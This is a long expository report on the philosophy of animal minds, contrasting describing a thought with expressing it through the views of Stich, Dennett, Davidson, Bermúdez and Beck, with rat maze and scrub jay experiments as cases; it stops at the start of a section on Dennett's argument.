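# Describing and expressing thoughts: what human language can say about animal and artificial minds

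## What it is to describe a thought and what it is to express one

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether we can say in human language what an animal thinks. A common example is a dog digging for a bone. Most people would explain the digging by saying "the dog thinks that there is a bone down there". But the words "there is a bone down there", like every obvious replacement, get the dog's thought slightly wrong. Some philosophers have concluded that the dog has no thought to report. Others think it has a thought that human language can describe, even though no human sentence matches it. The same problem arises for any mind, including an artificial one, that works very differently from a human mind.

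### The search for the dog's sentence

In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1979) describes a dog, Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and then paws at the spot. It seems natural to say that Fido believes there is a meaty bone in the yard. But Fido presumably has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale. He could not tell a real bone from a plastic one with a well-flavoured soy coating, and nobody could explain the difference to him. Most speakers would balk at attributing beliefs about bones to a person who knew so little about them and could not be taught, so it looks wrong to attribute them to Fido. The same reasoning counts against using "meat", "yard" or "bury" to describe what he believes.

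Laura Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, finds that a more general word, "food", doesn't capture the dog's thought either. It still implies too much, because the dog may have no idea that food is something every animal must eat to survive. It is also too coarse. The dog prefers bones to vegetables or noodles and gnaws nothing else the way it gnaws bones, so it somehow tells bones apart from other food and is probably digging for something more specific than food.

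Longer phrases do not work any better. Daniel Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), imagined a dog in front of a dish of beef. The candidates for the dog's thought range from "my dish is full of beef" to a clumsy clause about red, tasty stuff that differs from the usual dry stuff. English speakers can tell these thoughts apart and invent endless new ones, but Dennett held that no sentence in the series gives the dog's exact thought.

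Knowing exactly which objects Fido recognizes as bones would not supply the missing words. Stich imagined that psychologists had studied Fido for years and had found a list of geometrical, chemical and other properties, P1 to Pn, such that Fido treats an object as a bone when and only when it has all of them. A bone with these properties is now in front of him, and he tenses with anticipation. The sentence "Fido believes that there is an object in front of him which is P1 and P2 and ... Pn" is an even worse candidate than the one about a bone, since only someone who knew a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

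How much the failed search proves depends on how much a creature must know to think about bones. Small children think about bones without knowing that they are organs. Andrés Crelier (2020), in *Expresar en palabras el pensamiento animal*, makes a similar point about water. Most people connect water with rain and desert dwellers may not, but nobody concludes that desert dwellers have no thoughts about water. Someone with a relaxed standard can therefore say that "bone" is close enough to what the dog thinks. That is enough to predict where the dog will dig, but it leaves open whether the match could ever be exact.

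### Sharing a content and being true of it

Dennett responded to the problem by distinguishing between expressing a thought and describing one. Expressing a thought means producing words with the same content as the thought, so an expression fails if its content differs at all. Describing a thought means stating facts about its content, in words that must be true of that content but need not share it. The list P1 to Pn fails to express Fido's belief, but it is an excellent description of the concept he uses.

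Dennett thought that a human sentence "cuts too fine" to express a dog's thought, because it draws distinctions the dog does not draw. He also made the more contested claim that a description of the thought could in principle leave nothing out.

Later writers have restated the distinction in ways that make it easier to apply. For Danón, a speaker who describes a foreign content is talking about how the two systems of representation compare, as a translator does in a footnote to a word that has no equivalent, and is no longer using words to say the same thing. Crelier distinguishes two kinds of attribution by what the speaker claims. In a direct attribution, the speaker claims that the thinker has the very concepts that appear in the report. In an indirect one, the speaker uses any convenient concepts to pick out a content, and attributes only that content. "The dog believes that the head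 of the bank has arrived" can be a good indirect attribution even though the dog has no concept of a bank, because the listener has one and can tell from the phrase which person the dog is excited about.

A speaker can describe a claim without expressing it, as in the sentence "Einstein's most famous equation is true". The equation is E = mc². According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy*, it equates the energy of a physical system with its mass multiplied by the square of the speed of light. Someone who has never studied physics can say the sentence, believe it on good authority, and be right. But the speaker has only referred to the claim by its author and its fame, and has not stated it, so a listener learns nothing about energy or mass.

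The other case, from Beck (2019), *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, is translating the *Mona Lisa* into words. One can write that the painting shows a woman with a sly smirk, but there are countless ways to smirk slyly. A whole paragraph would narrow the range but still not show her particular smile. One could go further and list the colour of every point on the canvas. For Beck, such a list would be instructions for making a copy, not a translation. He compares it with a list of the keys to press to reproduce the front page of a newspaper. That list is about keys rather than the news, just as the list of colours is about points on a canvas rather than a smiling woman.

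Anyone who knows the equation can state it, so a speaker who can describe it but not state it only lacks knowledge of it. More knowledge does not help with the portrait, because a viewer who has studied every inch of it is no closer to a sentence with the same content. People can at present only describe what a dog thinks, but that does not settle whether the dog's thought is like the equation or like the portrait. Much of the philosophical dispute is about this question.

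### Representation, content and the other basic terms

A representation is a state of a mind or system that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. When a frog shoots its tongue at a thrown ball bearing, something in the frog has gone wrong, and the possibility of such errors distinguishes representations from other states. The error itself is harder to specify. Dennett asks whether the frog took the ball bearing for a fly, for airborne food or for a moving dark shape.

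That is a question about content, which is what a representation presents as being the case and how it presents it. Danón follows a common practice in philosophy and divides content into a referent, the thing or situation the representation is about, and an aspect, the way that thing appears in it. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" apply to exactly the same figures, but the first picks them out by their sides and the second by their angles. A difference in aspect can have large effects on behaviour. Brutus wanted to kill Caesar, but to act on that he had to see the man standing on his left as Caesar, and he would not have stabbed him if he had mistaken him for Cassius.

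What a dog thinks about a bone could differ in content from what its owner thinks in two ways. The dog might group with bones some things that are not bones, or represent a bone as something to eat and never as part of a skeleton. A sentence can therefore pick out the right object in the right hole and still fail to express what the dog thinks.

A proposition is something true or false that a that-clause can pick out, as in "she thinks that it is snowing". Speakers of English, French and German can all state the proposition that snow is white. Deciding whether two sentences state the same proposition is harder. Dennett compares "Bill hit Sam" with a long-winded sentence that names Bill as the agent of the hitting and Sam as its victim. A natural test is whether somebody could believe one without believing the other, but it is hard to see how to run that test on a creature that does not speak.

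Concepts are reusable components of thought. A person who can think that the dish is full of beef, and that the bucket is full of water, can also think that the bucket is full of beef. Philosophers disagree about how freely a component must recombine to count as a concept, and therefore about whether animals have concepts. Danón notes that animals do not meet Beck's strict standard, and she prefers a looser one that some of them may meet.

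Format is the way a representation encodes its information, for example the way a sentence, a map or a picture does. Each format has its own basic elements, rules for combining them and way of giving the combinations meaning. Philosophers usually assume that the same information can appear in several formats, as when a map and written directions both show the way to the station. They disagree about whether changing the format always preserves the content.

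Finally, an attribution is a statement that a creature or system thinks, wants or represents something. The standard form is "x believes that p", where x is the believer and p a proposition. A speaker who uses this form may mean to express the belief or only to describe it, and the grammar does not show which. Suppose Todd believes that the Postmaster General is Irish and does not know that the Postmaster General is his neighbour. The report "Todd believes that his neighbour is Irish" is false on one reading, because Todd does not think of the man as his neighbour. It is true on another reading, which philosophers call transparent, because there "his neighbour" only identifies whom the belief is about.

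The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed in 1973 that talk about the beliefs of animals is fully transparent. "The dog believes that his master is at the door" would then mean that the dog has some concept that picks out this man, another that picks out this door, and a third for the relation between them. This is a description in Dennett's sense, though Dennett only drew the distinction more than twenty years later. Stich objected that ordinary English has no such construction, because even on the transparent reading a speaker may exchange one name for another but not one predicate for another. He granted that philosophers could introduce one. His objection is therefore a problem for Armstrong's account of how people actually talk, but it doesn't rule out talking about a belief without stating its content.

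### Having a thought, knowing it and putting it into words

Arguments about animal minds often confuse three questions: whether the creature has a thought, whether anyone can know which thought it is, and whether human words can have the same content. These questions can have different answers. For example, a stranger on a train may be thinking something that no other passenger could guess, but that any of them could express once the stranger told them. The portrait is the reverse case, because everything in it is visible but no sentence has the same content.

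Inferring "it has no beliefs" from "nobody can say what it believes" is just as risky. This follows only if a belief must have content that the people reporting it can specify, and Stich saw no good argument for that. A scientist in the distant future who taught students a theory unlike anything known today would be expressing beliefs that nobody alive now could report. Stich also allowed for organisms or automata whose inner states interact as beliefs and desires do, but whose beliefs are arbitrarily different in content from human ones.

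The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that animals cannot think. He started with an example from another philosopher, Norman Malcolm, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, in which a dog chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. Does the dog believe that the cat is in the oak, in the oldest tree in the yard or in the one that smells best? Not knowing how to choose is a problem about knowledge. Davidson went on to argue that a creature without language cannot have beliefs at all. This is a much stronger claim, about whether the beliefs exist, and it needs its own support. Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*, therefore call Davidson's argument ontological and Stich's epistemological, and they reject both.

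The case of Sarah, a chimpanzee who spent most of her life as a research subject, suggests that some of the difficulty would remain even if animals could talk. When shown a person struggling to reach some bananas, she chose a stick over a key, and when shown a person stuck in a cage, she chose the key. The researchers credited her with the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others doubted that these human concepts fitted her point of view. Sarah also learned a rudimentary language, but according to Beck, this only replaced the question of what she was thinking with the question of what her words meant.

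Animals do express themselves in another sense of the word, as when a dog yelps in pain. In *Expression and Meaning*, Dorit Bar-On distinguishes a creature's act of showing its state of mind from the relation between a sentence and the proposition it states. From here on, this report uses "express" only in the second sense, because only that sense bears on whether human words can have the same content as an animal's thought.

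### Five positions

Philosophers have taken five main positions on thoughts that seem hard to put into human words. The first, which has roots in Davidson's argument, is that a thought no sentence captures is not a definite thought. José Luis Bermúdez, whose interpretation of rat maze experiments Crelier summarises, holds that careful experiments can find the right sentence. Dennett thinks people can describe the thought in full without finding a sentence that captures it. Beck argues that animals do not think in a sentence-like format, so sentences can only approximate their thoughts. The fifth position is that the obstacle is content rather than format, and that some minds may have contents that no human language has.

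## The view that a thought no sentence captures is not a definite thought

If no sentence captures what a dog thinks, the reason may be that the dog has no thought definite enough to capture. This view comes mainly from Donald Davidson, who argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with a language can have beliefs. His case combines an argument about what gives a belief its content with an argument about what it takes to have any beliefs at all. Only the first bears directly on the search for a sentence that captures the dog's thought.

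### The dog at the oak

In *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of "Rational Animals", Davidson starts from a story Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs straight at an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak, and Malcolm held that this would almost certainly be right.

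The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog thinks of it that way too. Such a question has an answer for a person. As Todd's belief about the Postmaster General shows, replacing one phrase with another for the same thing can make a true report of a belief false. Davidson uses this as a test of whether a report is about a belief at all, and he cannot see what would make one report about the dog true and the other false. Diana Couto's *Can There be Thought Without Words?* (2022) quotes his reason from "Thought and Talk", which is that without speech there is too little evidence to support such fine distinctions.

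On Armstrong's transparent reading, a speaker reports only that the dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it, without saying how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson replies that this report still implies that the dog thinks of the tree in some way. One possibility is that the dog thinks of it as a tree, but Davidson doubts that any creature could do so without many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He gives no fixed list and requires no particular belief. But if the dog has hardly any of them, he sees no reason to call its belief a belief about a tree, let alone an oak.

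Davidson thinks every belief has its content because of its place in a dense network of other beliefs, so a belief in a different place would be a different belief. In *Representation and Interpretation*, he gives the example of someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, and so should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she then says something that seems to put Tahiti west of Honolulu, her listeners have probably misunderstood her. Hopes, fears and doubts depend on the network too, since nobody can fear that the cat is in the oak without having beliefs about cats and oaks.

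So anyone who credits the dog with a belief about the oak should have some idea how to find out whether it has the supporting beliefs. Davidson says that, wherever we start, we soon reach beliefs that nobody would know how to look for in a dog, and without them the first attribution looks insecure. He adds that a creature whose behaviour lacks the complexity of such a network has no thoughts. On this view, if the dog lacks the network, the question of what exactly it believes about the tree has no answer, because nothing makes its state one belief rather than another.

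### Why Davidson needed a second argument

Davidson wrote that the need for a network suggests only that there can't be much thought without language. The obvious objection was that people explain and predict what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and often have no better method. He replied that an onlooker who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain the path of one by saying that it wants to destroy an aircraft. That explanation would be reasonable but wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who built the missile. Davidson admitted that animals behave much more like people than missiles do. To show that crediting dogs with beliefs and desires is the same kind of mistake, he needed a condition for having beliefs that only creatures with language can meet.

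Davidson held that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thought that such surprise involves realising that one's belief was false, which takes some grasp of what a belief is. He argued that only creatures who interpret each other's speech acquire that grasp. If he was right, a creature without language has no beliefs at all, not even one that an English sentence would match perfectly. The argument therefore does not show which contents words can capture.

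Adina Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, directs most of her criticism at this second argument. She objects that "concept of belief" can mean several things. If it means the ability to work out what someone with a false belief will do, then on the usual view children acquire it at about four, yet two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If it means noticing that the world is not as one took it to be, infants seem to have it long before they speak. In one experiment, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen and looked longer when the screen came down and only one toy was there. Monkeys react in the same way. Roskies concludes that the argument is convincing only if one switches between the demanding and the undemanding meaning. Defenders of Davidson can reply that looking longer is not the same as realising that one was wrong, but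 the dispute does not settle what the dog at the oak believes.

### Stich and the standards for reporting beliefs

Stich's argument about the content of animal beliefs in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979) rests on the standards people apply when they report one another's beliefs, not on a theory of what makes a belief the belief it is. By those standards, Fido the dog knows too little about bones for "bone" to be the right word in a report of his belief, and no other word is better. Kristin Andrews and Ljiljana Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, report his claim that no discovery about an animal would allow people to say what it believes. Reports about Fido's beliefs may still help people predict what he will do, but reports about a chess computer's beliefs may likewise help them predict what the computer will do.

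Andrews and Radenovic take Stich to conclude that it makes no sense to credit animals with beliefs, but he saw no good argument for that conclusion. His own answer to whether animals have beliefs was "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't," which Couto notes he borrowed from his young son.

Andrews and Radenovic also think that he sets the standard for having a concept too high. A doctor can report accurately enough that her patient believes he has broken a bone, even though she knows far more about bones than he does. So a report of belief can be accurate enough despite large differences between two networks of beliefs. This doesn't make "bone" the right word for Fido's belief, since Fido, unlike the patient, can't learn from the doctor.

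### From a poor match to no definite thought

If Davidson is right that a belief's identity depends on its place in a network of beliefs, and that the dog's network differs greatly from a human one, then the dog does not have the belief a person would express by saying "the cat went up the oak". The sentence does not have the same content as the dog's thought, but the thought may still have a definite content of its own.

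A comparison with chess shows the gap. A knight is a knight because of how the rules allow it to move. If a carved horse in an unfamiliar board game moves differently, it is not a knight, but it still has a definite role in that game. It would have no role only if the game had no rules. Similarly, the dog might connect the oak with smells, with the way home and with places where cats go and dogs can't follow. These connections are few and strange by human standards, but they might be enough to make its belief about the oak different from its other beliefs and from any belief a person has.

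The conclusion that the dog has no definite thought also depends on the premise that a belief has a definite content only if an interpreter could state that content in her own words. Part of this premise comes from Davidson's general theory of mind, which Roskies calls interpretationism. On this theory, a creature has whatever beliefs an interpreter would attribute to it in the most coherent and charitable interpretation of its behaviour, and there are no further facts about what it believes. If many interpretations fit the dog equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct.

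In a passage of *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson moves from a claim about what people can recognise as thought to a claim about what thoughts exist. He first says that people cannot recognise something as thought if it departs too far from their own norms of rationality, then corrects himself: "Better say: what is too far out of line is not thought." Ulrike Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, questions this kind of step by asking whether our inability to tell how animals represent the world entails anything about how they actually do it. Someone who rejects interpretationism would say that it does not.

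An interpretationist need not accept the whole premise. By "out of line" Davidson meant irrational, and a dog that barks up the oak after seeing the cat run towards it is not irrational. Roskies points out that many animals make foraging decisions close to the best available, and that Davidson would not deny that a person has beliefs just because she stayed silent. An interpreter might also work out much of the dog's network of beliefs without having words that match it. She could record which things the dog treats alike, what it expects of each, and how its behaviour changes when those expectations turn out wrong. This would describe the belief by its place among the dog's other beliefs, without expressing it.

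The premise therefore has to be that discovering a content means being able to express it, not just that contents can be discovered. "Rational Animals" contains no argument for that, and Davidson rejected a closely related claim. He saw no reason to hold that people can't think what they can't say, and he denied that each thought depends on the existence of a sentence expressing it. His thesis was that a thinker must have a language. The view that a thought no sentence captures is not definite is thus stronger than his, although his separate argument against untranslatable languages might lend it some support.

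### How much of a network is enough

Roskies replies only briefly to the argument about content. As she reconstructs it, beliefs have definite content and language has definite content, so beliefs require language. This is a fallacy, like concluding that snow must contain milk because both are white. The argument would work only if nothing except language had definite content, and she finds no case for that. Her reply is a little hasty, because Davidson's claims about the network are an attempt to make that case. Her other points also apply to those claims. She doubts that all human beliefs have definite content. And even if definite content did require a language, it might be an inner one, such as the "language of thought" in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor believed animals think.

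Hans-Johann Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, takes a position between denying thought to animals and holding that their thoughts differ from human ones only in degree. He finds the argument from the concept of belief unconvincing. He thinks the arguments from networks and from the fine distinctions in reports of belief show how far thought depends on language, but that neither rules out simple thoughts in animals. Even reports of those simple thoughts are "incongruous", he argues, because human words carry conceptual connections that the animal lacks. Someone who says that the dog thinks the cat is in the tree is using "tree" with all its links to soil, leaves and fire. Glock therefore takes the network argument as a good reason to distrust the wording of such a report, but not to deny that the dog has a thought.

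Crelier's example of a desert nomad, taken from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, raises the question of how different two networks can be before a report becomes false. People credit the nomad with the concept of water even though the nomad may not connect water with rain. If every link mattered, they would be wrong. Davidson's defenders can easily answer that he never required any particular link. The nomad and a city dweller both know water as a liquid that people drink and keep in containers, and in many situations they can be sure that they mean the same by "this is water". A dog shares much less with either of them and cannot say what it means.

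Crelier accepts that the nomad's difference is small but denies that language marks the point where differences become too large. Ways of thinking also differ between cultures, historical periods and speakers of the same language. Some of our ancestors made tools before they could speak, and their thoughts were presumably not far from those of other primates. When their descendants learned to speak, they presumably kept having some of the same kinds of thoughts. If so, it is hard to see why those thoughts became definite only then. Davidson accepted borderline cases but insisted that the difference between having some beliefs and having none is large. He did not say how many shared beliefs are enough.

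A better defence is to deny that the dog's connections form a network of beliefs at all. The sight of the oak may lead the dog to expect a cat, but a habit is not a reason. Couto stresses that snails, plants and missiles also respond differently to different things. She quotes Davidson, who compares toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither the dog nor the bathtub acquires a concept. In the chess comparison, the dog's behaviour would show regularities but no rules, so the carved horse would have no role. This answers the objection, but it makes the argument about content depend on a further claim, that only creatures with language act for reasons.

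Couto defends Davidson by weakening his conclusion. She reads him as a sceptic who held that nobody can ever confirm that a creature without language thinks, but who did not deny that it might. Some passages support her. In "Thought and Talk" he called one of his lines of reasoning a proposal that nobody need accept. But "Rational Animals" says that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has a language, which is hard to read as mere doubt. Scepticism also differs from the view that the dog's thought is indefinite, because the dog at the oak may believe something definite even if nobody can confirm what it believes.

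## The view that experiments can find the right sentence

José Luis Bermúdez thinks a well-designed experiment can often answer questions such as whether a dog barking at an oak thinks of it as the oldest tree in the yard. Watching the dog bark will not show this. In *Thinking without Words* (2003) he argues that rival sentences about what an animal thinks imply different behaviour in some situation, so a researcher who can create that situation can find out which sentence is right. Crelier notes that the method works only for certain aspects of a thought, in very specific settings.

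### Four sentences about a rat in a maze

In Bermúdez's example, a rat in a cross-shaped maze runs from the end of one arm to the centre and must then choose the arm that contains food. Once it chooses correctly every time, it has clearly learned something about where the food is, but it could be representing the place in several ways. Bermúdez considers four sentences that might describe what it has learned: the food is at the end of a series of bodily movements, or it is at coordinates (x, y) in a space centred on the rat's own body, in the space of the maze, or in the space of the room around the maze.

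Suppose the rat always starts in the south arm during training and finds the food in the east arm, so it always turns right. The experimenter can then start it from the north arm, or rotate the whole maze 180 degrees and still start the rat from the south side of the room. Each sentence predicts which side of the room the rat will head for.

| How the rat represents the food's location | Start moved to the north, maze unmoved | Maze turned halfway round, start still in the south |
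|---|---|---|
| End of a series of movements | West | East |
| Place relative to its body | West | East |
| Place in the maze | East | West |
| Place in the room | East | East |

Turning the maze is a fair test only if a rat can tell the arms apart, for instance by texture or smell, because a cross with identical arms is the same after half a turn.

According to Crelier, Bermúdez holds that trained rats still reach the food from a new starting point. This rules out the hypothesis that they represent the food by a series of movements and, for similar reasons, the hypothesis that they represent it by its place relative to their bodies. Neither test in the table distinguishes these two hypotheses, but blocking the path could. A rat that had only memorised its movements would be stuck, whereas a rat that represented the food as ahead and to the right could try another route. To find out whether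 the rats represent the food by its place in the maze or in the room, experimenters vary the starting point and the maze's position in the room. Bermúdez concludes that the rats represent the food by its place in the maze.

### What the maze studies found

The original studies don't fit that conclusion well. In *Place vs. Response Learning*, Goodman (2021) traces the cross-shaped maze to the psychologist Edward Tolman, whose laboratory designed two tasks for it in 1946. Tolman wanted to test his rival Clark Hull's view that habits linking a stimulus to a response explain maze running. In the place task, the rats started from opposite arms on different trials and the food stayed in the same place. In the response task, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. Rats learned the place task much faster.

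This is evidence that rats don't usually find food by repeating a series of movements. But Tolman's team also concluded that rats can acquire a disposition to turn a certain way, though less easily. They used "place" to mean a place in the room, such as "under the window" or to the left of the radiator. They considered whether rats follow features of the path itself, such as a pattern of knotholes, but dismissed the idea because an earlier experiment suggested that rats find it hard to use cues inside a maze. So the studies that introduced the cross-shaped maze favour describing the food's location relative to the room, which Bermúdez rejects, over describing it relative to the maze, which he accepts. Rats might do better with cues inside a maze if its arms differed more obviously.

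Later, Tolman's former student Hugh Blodgett and a colleague trained rats with one starting point, one food location and a single landmark, a reflective disc just outside the maze, and then moved the disc to the other side of the room. This would make a rat choose the opposite arm if it had been using the disc, but not if it had learned a turn. After years of conflicting results from several laboratories, researchers came to accept that either strategy can dominate. Goodman lists the amount of training, the look of the surroundings and the animal's emotional arousal among the factors that determine which one does. The two strategies depend mainly on different parts of the brain, the hippocampus for places and the dorsolateral striatum for turns.

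"The rat thinks that the food is at ..." therefore has no single correct ending for all rats. Bermúdez could accept this, since his method can still test one rat at one stage of its training, but the same method casts doubt on his choice of the maze. A more serious worry is that the method can only compare sentences that somebody has thought of. Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, propose that animals combine learned associations with path integration, which means tracking their position from their own movements. In their model, this is enough to explain new shortcuts and detours without an internal map. If they are right, a rat that reaches the food from a new starting point may not represent it at coordinates in the maze or the room, in which case none of Bermúdez's four sentences would be correct.

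### Scrub jays and the decayed worms

Researchers can test sentences about the condition of things an animal can't see by studying birds that hide food and come back for it. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment with scrub jays, which prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts. On each trial a jay hid one of the foods in one half of a sand-filled tray. It hid the other food in the other half 120 hours later, and four hours after that it could search both halves. By then the worms had been buried for either four hours, and were still fresh, or 124 hours.

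One group of jays had learned in training that worms are rotten after 124 hours. On the test trials the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds could not see or smell what they had hidden. This group began with eight birds, but the experimenters left out three that failed to store both foods. Four of the remaining five searched the worm side first after four hours, and all five searched the peanut side first after 124 hours.

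The jays might simply have forgotten worms faster than peanuts. To check this, Clayton and Dickinson gave another group fresh worms after both delays in training, so that these birds never learned that worms rot. All of them searched the worm side first on both tests. According to the review *Time in mind*, a later experiment also ruled out the possibility that the jays were relying on how familiar each tray was.

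Crelier concludes that the jays can have simple but precise thoughts such as "the worms are rotten". The results from another group in the experiment make this less certain. In training, the experimenters removed these birds' worms during the long delay. On the test after 124 hours, 29 per cent of them searched the peanut side first, and the group showed no significant preference for either side. So expecting the worms to be missing also drew birds away from the worm side, though less strongly than expecting them to be rotten. A jay that switches to peanuts might be thinking that the worms have decayed, that the worms are gone, or that there is nothing good to eat on that side. Birds that had found rotten worms in training are more likely to be thinking about decay, but their choice of side does not show how they represent what is wrong with the worms.

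Later experiments rule out some of the alternatives. *Why might animals remember?* reports that scrub jays change their predictions about a hidden food when they discover that other food of the same kind has decayed at an unexpected rate. This requires connecting the kind of food with how it changes over time, so a general dislike of one side of the tray would not explain it. Nor would a fading memory explain why jays can learn to look for worms after a long delay but not after a short one. These findings make it likely that the jay represents the condition of the worms. Another test, perhaps with worms that turn bitter without rotting, would be needed to tell whether it represents them as decayed or just as bad to eat.

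A jay that has only two places to search and avoids the worms will end up at the peanuts whether or not it expects to find any. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, therefore added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing, and used delays of 4 and 76 hours. They replicated the earlier findings, but only four of their eleven jays completed both tests.

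Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, argues that such experiments do not show that animals remember events in their own past. A jay may keep updating what it knows about each hiding place, including whether the food there is still fresh, without recalling hiding the food. People likewise know when and where the Declaration of Independence was signed without having been there. This is a good reason to doubt the sentence "I hid worms there five days ago", but not "the worms there have decayed", because in Zentall's alternative the jay still knows whether the worms are fresh.

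A sentence also combines its parts into a single thought, but some animals may hold the same information in separate pieces. Zentall describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to report what a stimulus was, where it had appeared and how long ago. When the researchers asked about two of these in a row, the pigeons' answers did not fit a single combined memory. Three short sentences might describe these pigeons' memories better than one long sentence. Other experiments have found combined memories in scrub jays, rats and monkeys.

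### Does the animal have the concepts in the sentence?

Even if "the worms have decayed" does better than every rival sentence, the jay may lack the concepts in it. In *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007), Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels proposed criteria for deciding when an animal has a concept. Crelier builds on their proposal and first excludes simpler abilities that do not require concepts. Pigeons respond the same way to many different pictures of trees, but they may just be generalising from one stimulus to similar ones. A dog called Rico could match at least 200 spoken names to objects, but Newen and Bartels thought he had only associated sounds with things and did not understand names for classes of things.

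Newen and Bartels hold that an animal with concepts has stable representations of objects and their properties. It can represent one object as having different properties, and different objects as having the same property. It can also place a concept under a more general one, for example by representing green as a colour. Their best-known case is Alex, a grey parrot who could answer questions about an object's colour and shape, and could represent the same thing as red, round and wooden. Crelier thinks scrub jays meet at least part of this standard, because they can represent a worm as fresh or rotten, and can represent different insects as rotten. He says observation would have to show whether they also class worms and nuts together as food.

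These criteria test whether an animal can think of any object at any coordinates, as a person who has the concept of coordinates can. The maze experiments do not test this, because a rat that always finds its way to one piece of food has not shown that it can think of other objects at other coordinates.

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* (2020), Starzak and Newen proposed a less demanding standard, for beliefs rather than concepts. They start from cases that fall short of belief. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they smell oleic acid, so anyone who knows an ant has detected the smell can predict what it will do. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It can learn which people are dangerous, but it uses this information only to decide when to start the same routine. Beliefs are not tied to one response in this way. Of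 two people who believe the sun is shining, one might go to the beach and the other might stay at home.

Starzak and Newen say that people are justified in attributing a belief to an animal when it meets three conditions. Its behaviour must be flexible. That behaviour must come from states that mainly carry information and can combine with one another and with different desires. The animal must also be able to take in new information, sort it, and revise those states to fit. They treat these conditions as matters of degree, so a state can be more or less like a belief.

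Starzak and Newen apply the standard to rats in a maze with eight arms. A rat can learn that if it finds ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, it will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday, and they attribute to it a belief with roughly that content. They think the rat's state has separate components for the type of food, the place and the time. Zentall describes a similar experiment that supports this. Rats returned to the arm where they had found chocolate more often in the morning, when the experimenters restocked it, than in the afternoon, when they did not. But the sentence used to report the rat's belief also contains "if", and a rat might come to expect chocolate after certain experiences without ever thinking "if this, then that".

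Starzak and Newen do not claim that the match is exact. Someone who says that a three-year-old believes uncle Bob is coming tomorrow does not imply that the child can define "uncle", because listeners adjust for what three-year-olds understand. They can adjust similarly for rats. Starzak and Newen also leave open whether such beliefs involve concepts at all. Their proposal is a good defence of saying that rats have beliefs, and of saying roughly what they believe, but it does not provide the precise sentence Bermúdez was looking for.

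### Beck's objection

Jacob Beck agrees with Bermúdez that animals' silence is not the main obstacle to saying what they think. As Danón reports, Beck points out that one can learn whether a person prefers pears to apples by asking, but also by repeatedly offering both and seeing which the person takes. Similar experiments can test what an animal represents, even if they are hard to design. But Beck thinks that forty years of research have taught people a great deal about animal minds without bringing substantial progress towards sentences that capture exactly what animals think.

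He objects that a sentence in the maze example can fit the results better than its rivals and still contain concepts that the rat lacks. "The food is at coordinates (x, y) in the space of the maze" is about a pair of numbers measured along two axes from a chosen point. Nothing in the experiments suggests that rats think about numbers or axes. At most, the results show that this sentence is closer to the rat's thought than the other three.

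An experimenter could describe the food's position in centimetres east and north of a corner, or as a distance and an angle from the centre. A person could believe one description and not the other, for example because she made a mistake in converting between them, so by the usual test they express different thoughts. Yet both predict that the rat will go to the same spot, and no change to the starting point or the maze will distinguish them. The experiment therefore only narrows the choice to a family of sentences, at most one of which could have exactly the same content as the rat's thought.

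Bermúdez might answer that these differences are only differences of notation. If two sentences have the same implications for what the rat would do in every possible experiment, perhaps they don't differ in substance. That reply would suit an interpretationist like Davidson, but it is awkward for Bermúdez, whom Danón counts as a realist, a philosopher who holds that animals really have inner states with contents that affect what they do. A realist needs some further reason to think that such a state can't differ from a sentence in ways that no behaviour would reveal.

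Crelier replies that reports of human thoughts are never perfectly precise either, so animals differ from people only in degree. Beck answers that people at least have "best cases". If two friends are watching snow fall, one can be fairly sure that the other is thinking "it's snowing", and Beck knows of no animal case like it. Crelier suggests that a hunter and a dog chasing the same prey may share some fairly precise thoughts. That is plausible, but catching the prey shows only that their thoughts fit together well enough for the hunt.

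For rats, then, the method yields a description. "This rat finds the food by its place in the room and not by repeating its movements" can be true, informative and well supported even if no rat has the concept of a room, so it is an indirect attribution in Crelier's sense. The jays come closer to a case of expression, because some evidence suggests they can combine representations of different foods with representations of the foods' condition. Someone could reasonably propose that "those worms are bad now" has the same content as a jay's thought. To support that, researchers would have to show that the jay's concept of bad food applies to the same things as the speaker's and presents them in the same way, which takes more than showing that the sentence fits the evidence better than a rival.

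## The view that an inexpressible thought can still be fully described

The maze experiments yield a description of what a rat has learned. Dennett holds that human language draws distinctions too fine to express what a dog thinks, but that people could still describe that thought exhaustively, "leaving no mysterious residue at all". Colin Allen, Crelier and Danón have worked out how such descriptions might go. Their methods are useful even if Dennett is wrong that a description can be complete.

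### Dennett's argument

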